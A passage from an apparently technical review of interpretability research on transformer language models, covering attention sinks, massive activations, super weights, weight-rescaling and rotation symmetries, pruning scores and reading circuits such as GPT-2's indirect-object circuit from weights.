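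Sun, Chen and colleagues take the mean test as evidence that models store a constant. They suggest that models store it at the first token because every later token can attend to it, and at full stops and newlines because overwriting a token with little meaning loses little information. They also suggest that the values emerge only after a few layers because attention may first need to copy the tokens' meaning to other positions.

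In later layers, a constant stored at one token can reach other tokens only through attention, so that token needs a useful value vector. A sink that only absorbs attention needs a suitable key, but its value vector can be zero.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* separated the two by training models of about 60 million parameters with extra keys and values that belonged to no token. For comparison, one model had an extra learned token at the start of the input.

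| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned extra token | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Key, with its value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

An added key with its value fixed at zero replaces the first-token sink completely, while an added value alone hardly changes it. When the researchers instead fixed the key's value at a nonzero vector of length 1, 70.0% of heads still had a sink on the added key. At length 20, only 1.5% did, and the first-token sink returned in 25.9%. The heads seem to need a position to attend to that adds very little to their output. Models with the added key had no massive activations, whether its value was learned or fixed at zero, so in these small models the massive activations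 seem to serve to create the sinks.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reached the same result on an artificial task. A token put 99.3% of its attention on the sink when its correct output equalled its input, so that attention did not need to add anything, but only 1.2% when its correct output was zero. Setting the sink's value to zero left the error at 0.0187, but redirecting the attention to other tokens raised it to 0.144.

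A first-layer head in Gemma 7B appears to work this way on real text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise.

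The first token's short value vectors also seem to result from its use as a sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gave models of 124 million parameters an extra softmax entry that can receive attention but has no value vector to add to the output. The first token's share of attention fell to 0.5%, and its value vectors became about as long as those of later tokens.

At least in small models, this evidence favours the view that sinks absorb unused attention over the view that they supply a stored constant. A larger model such as Llama 2 7B might still have learned to use the small constant that its sinks add. Setting the value vectors of its spike tokens to zero, while keeping the attention shares unchanged, could test this.

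### Softmax and the need for a switch

Heads have unused attention because softmax forces the shares to add up to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested this by replacing the exponential function in attention with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately. When the scores didn't have to add up to one, 0.4% of heads had a sink. When the researchers divided the same sigmoid scores by their sum, the figure was 30.2%. The two models had similar losses, 3.70 and 3.74. (For the first, the researchers normalized the scores afterwards to compute the measure.)

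A head may also need to add something at one token and nothing at the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7B models with gates, factors that multiply the output of attention. When each output dimension had its own gate, calculated from the token's current vector, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 202. When the gates were learned but did not depend on the text, 42.2% of heads still had a sink.

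A constant gate can weaken a head on every token, but can't switch it off for particular tokens. The difference therefore suggests that sinks act as switches that depend on the text. When all heads shared a single gate per token, 31.2% of heads still had a sink, so heads seem to need separate switches.

Massive activations may not exist only to create sinks. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a modified softmax removed the sinks but left the massive activations in place. The modification adds 1 to the denominator, so the attention shares can add up to less than one. This is equivalent to adding a key with a fixed score of zero and a value vector of zero. The small models that lost both phenomena also had an added key, but they learned it and could adjust its score for each query, which may explain the different results.

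### Sinks as tags

*Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that sinks also carry information through a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, release", in which a sink attracts the attention of several tokens, its value vector marks them as a group, and later layers can use the mark. In one head with two sinks, the outputs clustered by which sink each token had attended to. The same clusters appeared in the residual stream of deeper layers.

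The clusters show that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Swapping the value vectors of the two sinks would better test whether they do. Exchanging the sink's value had little effect in the artificial task in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, but that task didn't require tags.

Sinks can work as tags only if their value vectors are long enough to have an effect and differ from one sink to another. In Llama 2 7B, normalization makes the vectors of the spike tokens almost identical, so their value vectors are too similar to be good tags. The tagging account may suit sinks that depend on the text and appear at later tokens, which are the ones *Attention Sinks* applies it to.

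### Limiting the mixing between tokens

Attention blends information from different tokens, and over many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input affects token j after L layers, and prove an upper limit:

effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ( ā₁ · ā₂ · … · ā_L ), with the sum over all paths from i to j

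C is the most any layer can magnify a change. A path passes through one token per layer. Each ā is the attention share along one step of the path, summed over the heads, plus a small extra term when the path stays at the same token. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, the shares between ordinary tokens fall to a tenth of what they would be without it, and the contribution of a path that crosses between tokens twice falls to about a hundredth. The formula gives only an upper bound on the effect, so it doesn't show how much mixing actually occurs.

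Researchers measured how much changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B, with and without the beginning-of-sequence marker. Without the marker, the effect was much larger and attention was more evenly spread.

This evidence is weakened by the possibility that removing the marker damages the model in other ways. The researchers also trained models of 120 million parameters in which the marker always came first. Removing it from one of these models reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.8% to 0.05%, but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma reacts similarly, the experiment compares a working model with one that predicts text badly.

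The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink rises from 46.0% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. Its lower threshold of 0.3 may explain the difference, since 99.0% of heads in Llama 3 8B already pass it, leaving little room for an increase in larger models.

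*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and other tokens. A token that receives most of the attention would otherwise spread its content to the other tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation shrinks that content to almost nothing before each attention block. This could explain the paper's finding that sinks can return without massive activations once the sink's value vector is removed, since no content is left to spread.

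### Short-range attention

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. They observed that heads with a sink give most of their remaining attention to these tokens. In a head that uses only the last few tokens, the sink can take the attention that would otherwise go to distant ones.

Unlike this account, the mixing account predicts that models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, because longer texts cause more mixing and sinks mainly serve to limit it. Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in their small models, where sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, the share of heads with a sink was 42.1% for training texts of up to 256 tokens, 46.3% for up to 1,024 and 46.0% for up to 4,096. The effect of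 length may level off early in larger models.

Excluding predictions near the start of a text had a much larger effect. A model trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144 had sinks in 5.8% of heads, and its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. This fits the short-range account, although sinks may form at later positions than the researchers checked. Finding few sinks at position 3,000 as well would cast serious doubt on the mixing account.

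### Rescaling through normalization

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers affect a model mainly by shrinking the other values, through either softmax or RMSNorm. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1. If one entry is raised to 64, RMSNorm shrinks the others to 0.71, and if it is raised to 128, they shrink to 0.45. A model can therefore control the size of all the other dimensions by adjusting one.

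The weights support this account. In one of the team's models, dimension 304 is large at every token, but its RMSNorm gain falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. With that gain, an entry of 64 in the example contributes only about 0.18 to the next block. The large entry therefore shrinks the other dimensions during normalization, while the small gain removes most of the entry itself. The last-layer outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues studied seem to work differently. Their size appears to come partly from large weights in the final normalization, and they add directly to the scores of common tokens.

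To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models and capped every entry of the residual stream at a fixed size. They did this with standard attention and with gated attention, which can reduce a head's output without a sink.

| Attention | Cap | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | 100 or 10 | – | Training failed |
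| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

A strict cap makes standard training fail but hardly affects the gated model. The gated model with a cap of 10 has a slightly lower loss than the standard model with no cap. Llama 2 7B collapses in the zero test because it learned to depend on its massive activations, but these results show that a language model can do without them if it has another way to control attention.

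The evidence that outlier dimensions also matter is weaker. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.003 increase in the gated model's loss to capping these dimensions, but the difference is small and they report only one figure for each setting. Adding a gate after each RMSNorm lowered the gated model's largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and its loss from 1.957 to 1.951. This gives some further support, since it is what one would expect if the outliers had served the same function as the added gate.

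In public models, outlier dimensions don't seem to depend on attention sinks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks built into its attention, and none of its real tokens acts as a sink or has massive activations, yet some dimensions remain large at every token. Massive activations can also occur in an outlier dimension, although in Llama 2 7B the two occupy different dimensions. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the value in dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others.

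Results conflict most on whether models need rescaling at all. With DynamicTanh, one large entry cannot shrink the rest, so training with it tests this. Qiu and colleagues could train a standard-attention model with DynamicTanh only at a low learning rate, and its loss was 0.25 higher (about 29% higher perplexity). Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model with DynamicTanh that was as good as their standard one. Differences in tuning might explain the conflicting results, but the 7B result makes it hard to argue that every good model needs outliers for rescaling.

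## Why ranking weights by size often misses the critical ones

If removing a few activations breaks a model, removing the weights that produce them should break it too. The simplest way to look for these weights is to sort all of the model's weights by absolute value and check the largest first. This works fairly well in BERT. It works poorly in newer models such as Llama, mainly because a weight's effect also depends on the input it multiplies.

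### Where size is a good guide

BERT normalizes the stream itself after each block, so the last step of every layer is

yⱼ = gⱼ · x̂ⱼ + bⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the normalized value in dimension j, gⱼ is the gain and bⱼ is a learned constant, the bias. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched these gains and biases without running the model. They looked for dimensions in which both weights lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's average, in at least half of the layers. In the 12-layer BERT-base, this selected dimensions 308 and 381. The same rule worked for four of the six BERT-type models they studied, and they had to loosen it for the other two.

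The researchers then set the gain and bias of both dimensions to zero in every layer, 48 weights in total, and compared the result with zeroing 48 gains and biases chosen in other ways.

| Weights set to zero | Loss on hidden words |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| Random gain-bias pairs | 2.32 |
| The pairs with the largest gains | 2.74 |
| The pairs with the largest biases | 3.42 |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 in all layers | 4.53 |

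Removing weights chosen by size alone does much more harm than removing weights chosen at random, but less than removing the two dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the weights that matter are both large and in the same position in many layers. The comparison may overstate the role of position, because a later layer's bias can restore a dimension lost in an earlier layer unless that dimension is removed in every layer.

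Ranking by size probably works here because LayerNorm scales values to a typical size of 1 before multiplying them by the gains, and then adds the biases directly. A large gain or bias therefore nearly always produces a large output. Dimensions 308 and 381 also stand out in some of BERT's ordinary matrices, but in preliminary tests, disabling the outlying weights of the embedding and linear layers made no significant difference.

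The critical normalization weight mentioned earlier, in spike dimension 2100 of Llama 2 13B, also suggests that the normalization gains matter, although Llama's gains scale only the copy of the residual stream that enters a block.

Unusually large weights are common in newer models too. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) compared the largest weight in each layer with the layer's 99th percentile. If the weights were normally distributed, the ratio would be a little over 2. All eight models with available data, from four families, had much larger ratios, up to 107 in one layer of OLMo-1-7B (a model from the Allen Institute for AI).

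These weights grow during training. In Pythia-70m, the largest weight did not stand out after one step, but it was 9.8 times the 99th percentile by step 5,000 and 14.3 times by the final step, 143,000. Ding shows this for one small model, but Kovaleva and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a BERT model, whose outlying gains and biases began to separate from the others after about 50,000 steps.

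Ding calls these outliers "super-weights", but their size alone doesn't justify the name. They are also too common to identify a particular block. In Qwen2.5 14B, the ratio is 17.3 in a typical layer and 23.7 in the most extreme one, yet only five of the model's 96 blocks create or cancel massive activations.

### How Yu and colleagues found super weights

Yu and colleagues report that removing a single weight can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to chance level. To find such a weight, they examine the inputs and outputs of W_down in each layer. If one input zᵢ and one output yₖ are both far larger than the rest, most of yₖ very likely comes from the term Dₖᵢzᵢ, where Dₖᵢ is the weight that connects them. The suspected weight is therefore in row k and column i of W_down.

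The researchers describe the method as data-free because it needs no dataset, but it still needs one pass through the model with a prompt, so it isn't a weight-only analysis. One prompt seems to be enough. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* repeated the search on 1,000 passages with OLMo-1B, and nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time.

A super weight can be large without being easy to find by size. In Llama 7B, as mentioned earlier, it isn't the largest weight, and removing 7,000 other very large weights does little harm. Someone testing weights one by one from the top of the list could therefore go through many harmless ones first. In OLMo-1B, the weights that the 2026 paper calls super weights are all in the top 1% by size, but the top 1% of 1.28 billion weights is nearly 13 million. Their average size is 0.206, while the largest weights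 in the model reach 0.83. (The paper uses "super weight" both for the published positions and for the largest weights, so these figures may describe either group.)

### Removing the largest weights

The same paper tested ten models. In five of them, it removed the weights whose positions Yu and colleagues had published. In the other five, it removed the two largest weights in W_down.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
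|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 published | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 published | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 largest | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 |
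| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 largest | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Altering the weights at published positions multiplies perplexity by 3,663 in OLMo-1B, while altering the largest weights in the last five models hardly changes it. Qwen's largest weights, at 1.20, are larger than OLMo-1B's. The paper is inconsistent about how it chose the weights for the two OLMo models. The results list them under published positions, but according to the method description, they came from a ranking by size. If the method description is right, ranking by size did identify the critical weights in the OLMo models.

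The abstract concludes that the effect doesn't apply to all language models. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a weight can be among the largest without being critical. It can't show that the last five models have no critical weights, because it removed only two weights from each, chosen by a method that may not find critical ones.

Llama 3.1 8B probably has critical weights, because removing three weights breaks its close relative Llama 3 8B, and the top two units are the same in Llama 3 8B and in DeepSeek's descendant of Llama 3.1 8B.

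Mao and colleagues have identified units to test in two of the other models. In Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of the spike comes from unit 1417, so the obvious experiment is to remove the largest entries of column 1417 in W_down. In the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, three units (5601, 3295 and 3750) produce the spike together. Such a model may have no single super weight. If one unit stopped working, the others would still write to the same dimensions, and RMSNorm would compensate for much of the loss in size.

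Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the largest weights, as a group, are more sensitive to change than ordinary ones. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B on school science questions, updating only selected weights. Training only the 4,096 largest lowered accuracy from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing, while training 4,096 random positions in W_down raised it to 64.18%. But training only the 100 largest lowered accuracy just as much, so a few critical weights among them could account for the whole drop. The researchers also ran the random comparison only once.

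### Massive weights

*House of Cards* picks massive weights, which are rows of the step-up block's W_gate and W_up, by the intermediate values they produce, so the weights themselves needn't be large. The paper tests them by zeroing the top five units' rows and, separately, by zeroing all the remaining rows of the two matrices. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections, with average accuracy on five tasks in brackets.

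| Model | Unchanged | Top five removed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2 (73.0%) | 122.7 (39.4%) | 21.0 (71.0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 (80.1%) | 7,707 (38.9%) | 6.9 (59.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 (81.3%) | 1,135 (38.1%) | 5.8 (76.4%) |

In Llama 3 8B, the five units have 40,960 weights in these two matrices, or 0.0005% of the model. Removing them does far more damage than removing thousands of times as many weights from the same matrices. Keeping only these five still more than doubles the 8B model's perplexity and lowers the 70B model's accuracy by about 20 points.

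*House of Cards* takes this as evidence that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. A simpler explanation is that the top five units produce the massive activations, so removing those units has nearly the same effect as setting the activations to zero.

Whole feed-forward networks can matter in the same way. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that, in models that route tokens among many such networks (called experts), a very small number of them are pivotal.

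### Identical models with different large weights

Many different sets of weights give a model exactly the same outputs, and the largest weights can be in different places in each set.

One can rescale a unit. Unit i adds the following to dimension k, where wᵢ and uᵢ are its rows of W_gate and W_up:

Dₖᵢ · SiLU(wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

Multiply the row uᵢ by a positive number c, and divide column i of W_down by c:

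(Dₖᵢ / c) · SiLU(wᵢ·x) · (c uᵢ·x) = Dₖᵢ · SiLU(wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

The output is the same for every input. With c = 100, a super weight in that column becomes a hundred times smaller and could drop far down a list sorted by size, but removing it would do the same damage. This rescaling doesn't work for W_gate, because SiLU(cz) is generally not c·SiLU(z), but it does work for the value and output matrices of an attention head.

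Gains also allow weights to be rescaled without changing the output, since one can fold a gain into the next matrix. A weight of 0.02 after a gain of 5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 after a gain of 1.

Rotation changes even more. Let R be a rotation of the residual stream, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. RMSNorm without gains depends only on a vector's length, which a rotation preserves:

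RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h)

Now rotate every embedding, replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and replace each matrix W that writes to it with RW. A matrix that reads the rotated stream then computes

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

so every attention score, every intermediate value and every prediction stays the same.

The two largest activations in Llama 2 7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose that R is a rotation whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, which is possible in 4,096 dimensions. Each of the two values then spreads evenly over all the dimensions. Ignoring the small entries, every entry of the rotated vector has a size of either

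(2,557 + 1,507) / 64 ≈ 63.5 or (2,557 − 1,507) / 64 ≈ 16.4

None of these reaches 100, so by the usual definition the spike token has no massive activations in the rotated model, even though the model's predictions are identical. The weights spread out in the same way. If a column of W_down has a single large entry of size s, the rotated column has 4,096 entries of size s/64. The super weight is gone, but the model depends on the column as much as before. Some quantization methods use such rotations deliberately.

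BERT gives a small example of how arbitrary the coordinates are. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base with the same configuration have outliers in different dimensions and with different signs.

These arguments show that size need not be informative, but training doesn't choose among equivalent models at random. Most training recipes include weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero. For a unit, this roughly favours the value of c that minimizes

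c²|uᵢ|² + |Dᵢ|² / c²

where Dᵢ is column i of W_down. At the minimum, the rescaled row and column are equally long. If the column has nearly all its length in a few entries, while the row spreads its length over thousands, the largest single weights will be in W_down. This may be why *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* found that W_down holds 80% of the ten largest weights and 52% of the hundred largest. In a trained model, then, a very large weight in W_down probably says something about the shape of its column. It says much less about how strongly the unit fires.

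### The input and the normalization after it

A weight of 0.5 in W_down adds 2,000 to the residual stream when its unit's activation reaches 4,000, while a weight of 1 adds at most 1 if its unit's activation never exceeds 1. How large a unit's activation can get depends on whether some token's vector lines up with the unit's input rows, and the entries of W_down don't contain that information.

Pruning methods, which remove unimportant weights to make a model smaller, provide a practical test of this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that scores each weight by

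size of the weight × size of the activation it multiplies

and removes the weights with the lowest scores for each output. On Llama and Llama 2, this worked significantly better than removing the smallest weights. The score also has a useful property that size lacks. If someone rescales a unit by c, the weight shrinks by the same factor by which the activation grows, so the score stays the same.

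Even this product doesn't capture everything, because RMSNorm changes the effect of what a weight writes. Suppose the super weight in Llama 2 7B supplies the whole value of 2,557 in dimension 2533. Removing it leaves −1,507 in dimension 1415, so the spike token's vector is still sparse. But in RMSNorm's output, before the gain is applied, the entries in these two dimensions change from about 55 and −32.5 to about 0 and −64, which turns the vector by about 60 degrees. Every attention block from layer 3 to layer 31 reads that vector and was trained with it in its original direction, so removing one weight in layer 2 can disrupt nearly the whole network.

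### What products of weights reveal

If only products of weights affect the output, it makes sense to search for extreme products. The matrix Uₖ from the quadratic account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues is such a product. Rescaling a unit leaves Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ wᵢuᵢᵀ unchanged, because the factors c and 1/c cancel. Its size can be computed directly from the weights:

‖Uₖ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dₖᵢ Dₖⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(uᵢ·uⱼ)

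This number is more informative than a single entry of W_down because the formula combines several factors. It is large when the weights into dimension k are large, the rows of W_gate and W_up are long, and the units' rows point in similar directions, so that the units reinforce one another. The researchers calculated it for all 131,072 combinations of output dimension and feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B, and only the spike dimensions of the step-up and step-down blocks stood out.

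Mao and colleagues combined the weights by input dimension instead. For each of the 2,048 input dimensions of the step-up block in Llama 3.2 1B, they computed the list of coefficients α, which shows how strongly each of the 8,192 units would respond to a very large value in that dimension. They then measured how concentrated the list is:

R(α) = log 8,192 + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = αⱼ² / Σᵢ αᵢ²

R is 0 when all units contribute equally and log 8,192 ≈ 9.011 when a single unit contributes everything. The gating dimension, 894, had the highest R, at 9.009, while the average was 2.908. The effect of dimension 894 therefore comes almost entirely from one unit, while an average dimension's effect is as concentrated as if about 450 units shared it equally.

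R measures concentration but not strength, so a dimension with tiny coefficients could still score highly. R may also work less well in other models. In the other five models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three units share most of the effect, which lowers R even for the true gating dimension.

Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, also found that a direction matters more than any single weight. They approximate parts of the model with a matrix and report that its leading right singular vector, the input direction the matrix stretches most, triggers very long token vectors. They attribute the vectors' later collapse to negative eigenvalues of a layer.

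None of this makes the results independent of the coordinates. Rotating the input of a block doesn't change the size of Uₖ, but rotating its output mixes the matrices of different dimensions, so the spike dimensions would no longer stand out. The gating dimension would disappear in the same way. A measure that survives both rescaling and rotation is the product of three lengths, with the gains folded in:

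strength of unit i = |wᵢ| · |uᵢ| · |Dᵢ|

The normalized input has length √d, so no unit can write a vector longer than d times this product. One could calculate this upper limit for all 352,256 feed-forward units of Llama 2 7B without running the model, but it wouldn't show whether any real token comes close to the direction a given unit responds to.

### The first token's path

For the first token, one can also answer that question from the weights. The first token attends only to itself, so one can calculate its vector at every layer, starting from its row of the embedding table, without knowing the rest of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this in their vocabulary test for all 32,000 possible first tokens of Llama 2 7B. The test takes about as much computation in the feed-forward blocks as processing eight texts of 4,096 tokens.

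This method uses no text, but it does calculate activations, so it amounts to running the model on one token at a time. Whether that counts as weight-only analysis is partly a matter of definition, and it hardly matters to someone who only wants to find the critical weights, since one pass with one token takes little compute. The method doesn't extend to the first full stop or newline in Llama 2 7B, because those tokens' vectors depend on the tokens before them.

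### Searching without looking at activations first

A stricter test of what weights reveal would be to pick out the suspicious block and dimensions from a whole model's weights, and only then run the model to check. The closest example is the work on BERT by Kovaleva and colleagues, who selected outlier dimensions from LayerNorm gains and biases alone and afterwards confirmed that the model depends on them. But they loosened their thresholds for two models, and their result concerns only LayerNorm weights, whose size is unusually easy to interpret.

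The evidence for massive activations in newer models is weaker. Mao and colleagues scanned only the step-up block, which they had found by looking for an output above 100 and more than ten times the median. Sun, Canziani and colleagues scanned every feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B, and their scan would have picked out the right ones. But they already knew which blocks those were, and the calculation relies on the assumption about SiLU that fails in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

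Ding scanned whole models without looking at activations, though for a different purpose. The method was to fit a curve to the middle 80% of the weights in each matrix and flag matrices with an unusual shape. Early feed-forward blocks were flagged in all seven Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or more, and the deviation was confined to roughly the first seven layers. The step-up blocks of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 8B are all in layers 4 to 7, so they may be related to the flagged blocks.

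The deviation is probably not a reliable sign of massive activations. None of the four 1.5B Qwen models showed it, yet Mao and colleagues found massive activations in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Moreover, the scan detected a group of unusually small weights, which Ding traced in one block largely to units that training had nearly switched off.

None of these studies appears to have tested a scan for massive activations on a model whose step-up block was still unknown. A fairly easy test would be to choose a measure and a cutoff using Llama 2 7B, apply them unchanged to the weights of several other model families, then record the activations and count the hits and false alarms. Qwen2.5 1.5B would be useful to include because SiLU switches off so many of its units and no single unit accounts for its spike.

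## Reading circuits from weights when extreme activations are present

Weight-only analysis can be used narrowly, to find the weights behind a massive activation, or more ambitiously, to read a whole circuit by working out which heads and feed-forward units pass information to one another. Researchers have had some success reading circuits this way in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Massive activations and attention sinks make this harder because they change what a connection does when the model runs, and the connection's weights don't show that change.

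### Three ways to find connections

Apart from biases and rotation, two products of an attention head's matrices describe what the head can do:

M_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and M_OV = W_O W_V

M_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and M_OV determines what it copies from them. Unlike individual weights, these products don't depend on how the head's matrices are scaled relative to each other.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score, which measures how well the output of an earlier head fits the input of a later one. Let W₁ be the earlier head's M_OV and W₂ the later head's matrix. Then

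CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If W₂ is the later head's M_OV, the score concerns what that head copies. If W₂ is M_QK, it concerns the head's keys, and with the transpose of M_QK it concerns the queries.

Singular value decomposition splits a head into simpler parts. It writes M_OV as a sum:

M_OV = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term, or component, reads the stream along the direction vᵢ, writes along the direction uᵢ, and has strength sᵢ, its singular value. Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 components. For M_QK, each component pairs a direction in the query token's vector with a direction in the key token's vector.

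The composition score of a single component is |W₂uᵢ| / ‖W₂‖. Since the vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, the squared score of the whole head is an average over its components:

CS(W₁, W₂)² = Σᵢ sᵢ² · (score of component i)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

This average can hide a strong connection. In 768 dimensions, a component that writes in a random direction scores about 0.036. Suppose one component scores 0.125, the other 63 score 0.036, and all are equally strong. The whole head then scores 0.039, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Scoring each component separately reveals the connection, but the singular value cancels out of the component's score, so a high score doesn't show how strongly the head writes.

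A third method uses features that a separate network has learned. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward block with many more units, of which only a few are active at any token. Each unit, or feature, reads the stream along an encoder vector and writes along a decoder vector. A feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer as follows:

contribution at token t = activation of the source at t × (decoder of the source · encoder of the target)

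The dot product in brackets is the connection weight, which is the same for every text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses connection weights to describe features by the tokens that activate them. Its method, WeightLens, keeps only connections at least three standard deviations from the average, because weaker ones are hard to tell from noise. It then runs the model and discards every token that fails to activate the feature, because strong connections don't always hold across contexts.

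### The indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small

The best-known test case is a sentence such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads responsible by running the model and altering its activations. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

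Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the same connections in the weights. When they scored whole heads, those known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones, but scoring components separately made the connections much clearer. Component 2 of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) connects to mover head 9.9 with a score five standard deviations above the average for its head. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its 64 components.

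To test whether the model uses these connections, the researchers removed single components from the weights. Their inhibition score is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-connected component of a single inhibition head lowered this score by 7% to 14% in most cases, although head 7.3 had little effect on its own. They also kept just one component in each inhibition head:

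| Components kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The one best connected to the mover head | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

Ranking components by singular value fails here too, because the one with the largest value is nearly useless for this task. The best-connected component preserves almost half of the effect by itself.

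The connections also affect the model's answers. Replacing the values along these directions with values from a nearly identical prompt reduced the preference for the correct name by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases. Directions trained to switch the answer did so in 45.1% of cases, so the directions found in the weights carry much of the relevant information.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to recover the circuit without running the model. Starting from component 6 of inhibition head 7.9, they scored its connections to heads in earlier and later layers. The known members of the circuit stood out, and they report finding almost the full circuit this way.

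This is a success for weight-only analysis, but the starting component belongs to a head that Wang and colleagues had already found by running the model, and the researchers judged by eye which heads stood out. They also found no outlying component for the connection between previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5, which is part of the same circuit.

A high score doesn't guarantee a large effect either. When the team searched for new connections to mover head 9.9, the strongest came from component 0 of head 8.3. This head seems to attend to words that suit the context. For example, about 35% of its attention goes to a noun after a suitable verb, and about 5% after an unsuitable one. But pushing the residual stream along the component's output direction raised the mover head's attention to the relevant token only from 9% to 12% on average, and results varied between examples.

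Query and key scores are also hard to compute in Llama and other models that rotate queries and keys, because the matrix between query and key is W_Qᵀ R W_K, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. One could calculate a separate score for each distance, but Merullo and colleagues did not try this. Researchers have since traced the indirect-object circuit in finer detail with the help of activations.

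### Errors that extreme activations can cause

The most obvious error is to treat an idle head as an active one. A head that gives 90% of its attention to a sink passes on only a tenth of what it could from other tokens, but its composition scores are the same as when it is fully active. Li found that three GPT-2 induction heads are idle in this way on ordinary text, attending mostly to the beginning-of-sequence marker. Merullo and colleagues treat high attention to tokens other than this marker as a sign that an inhibition head is active. They don't report how many high-scoring connections involve heads that are usually idle, so the size of the error is unknown.

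Another error is to overlook the implicit bias term that attention sinks supply in Llama 2 7B. No bias parameter contains this term, so someone who reads only the parameters could conclude that the attention blocks add nothing constant. That this would distort a circuit read from the weights is an inference, and the amount of distortion would depend on the size of the constant in each head.

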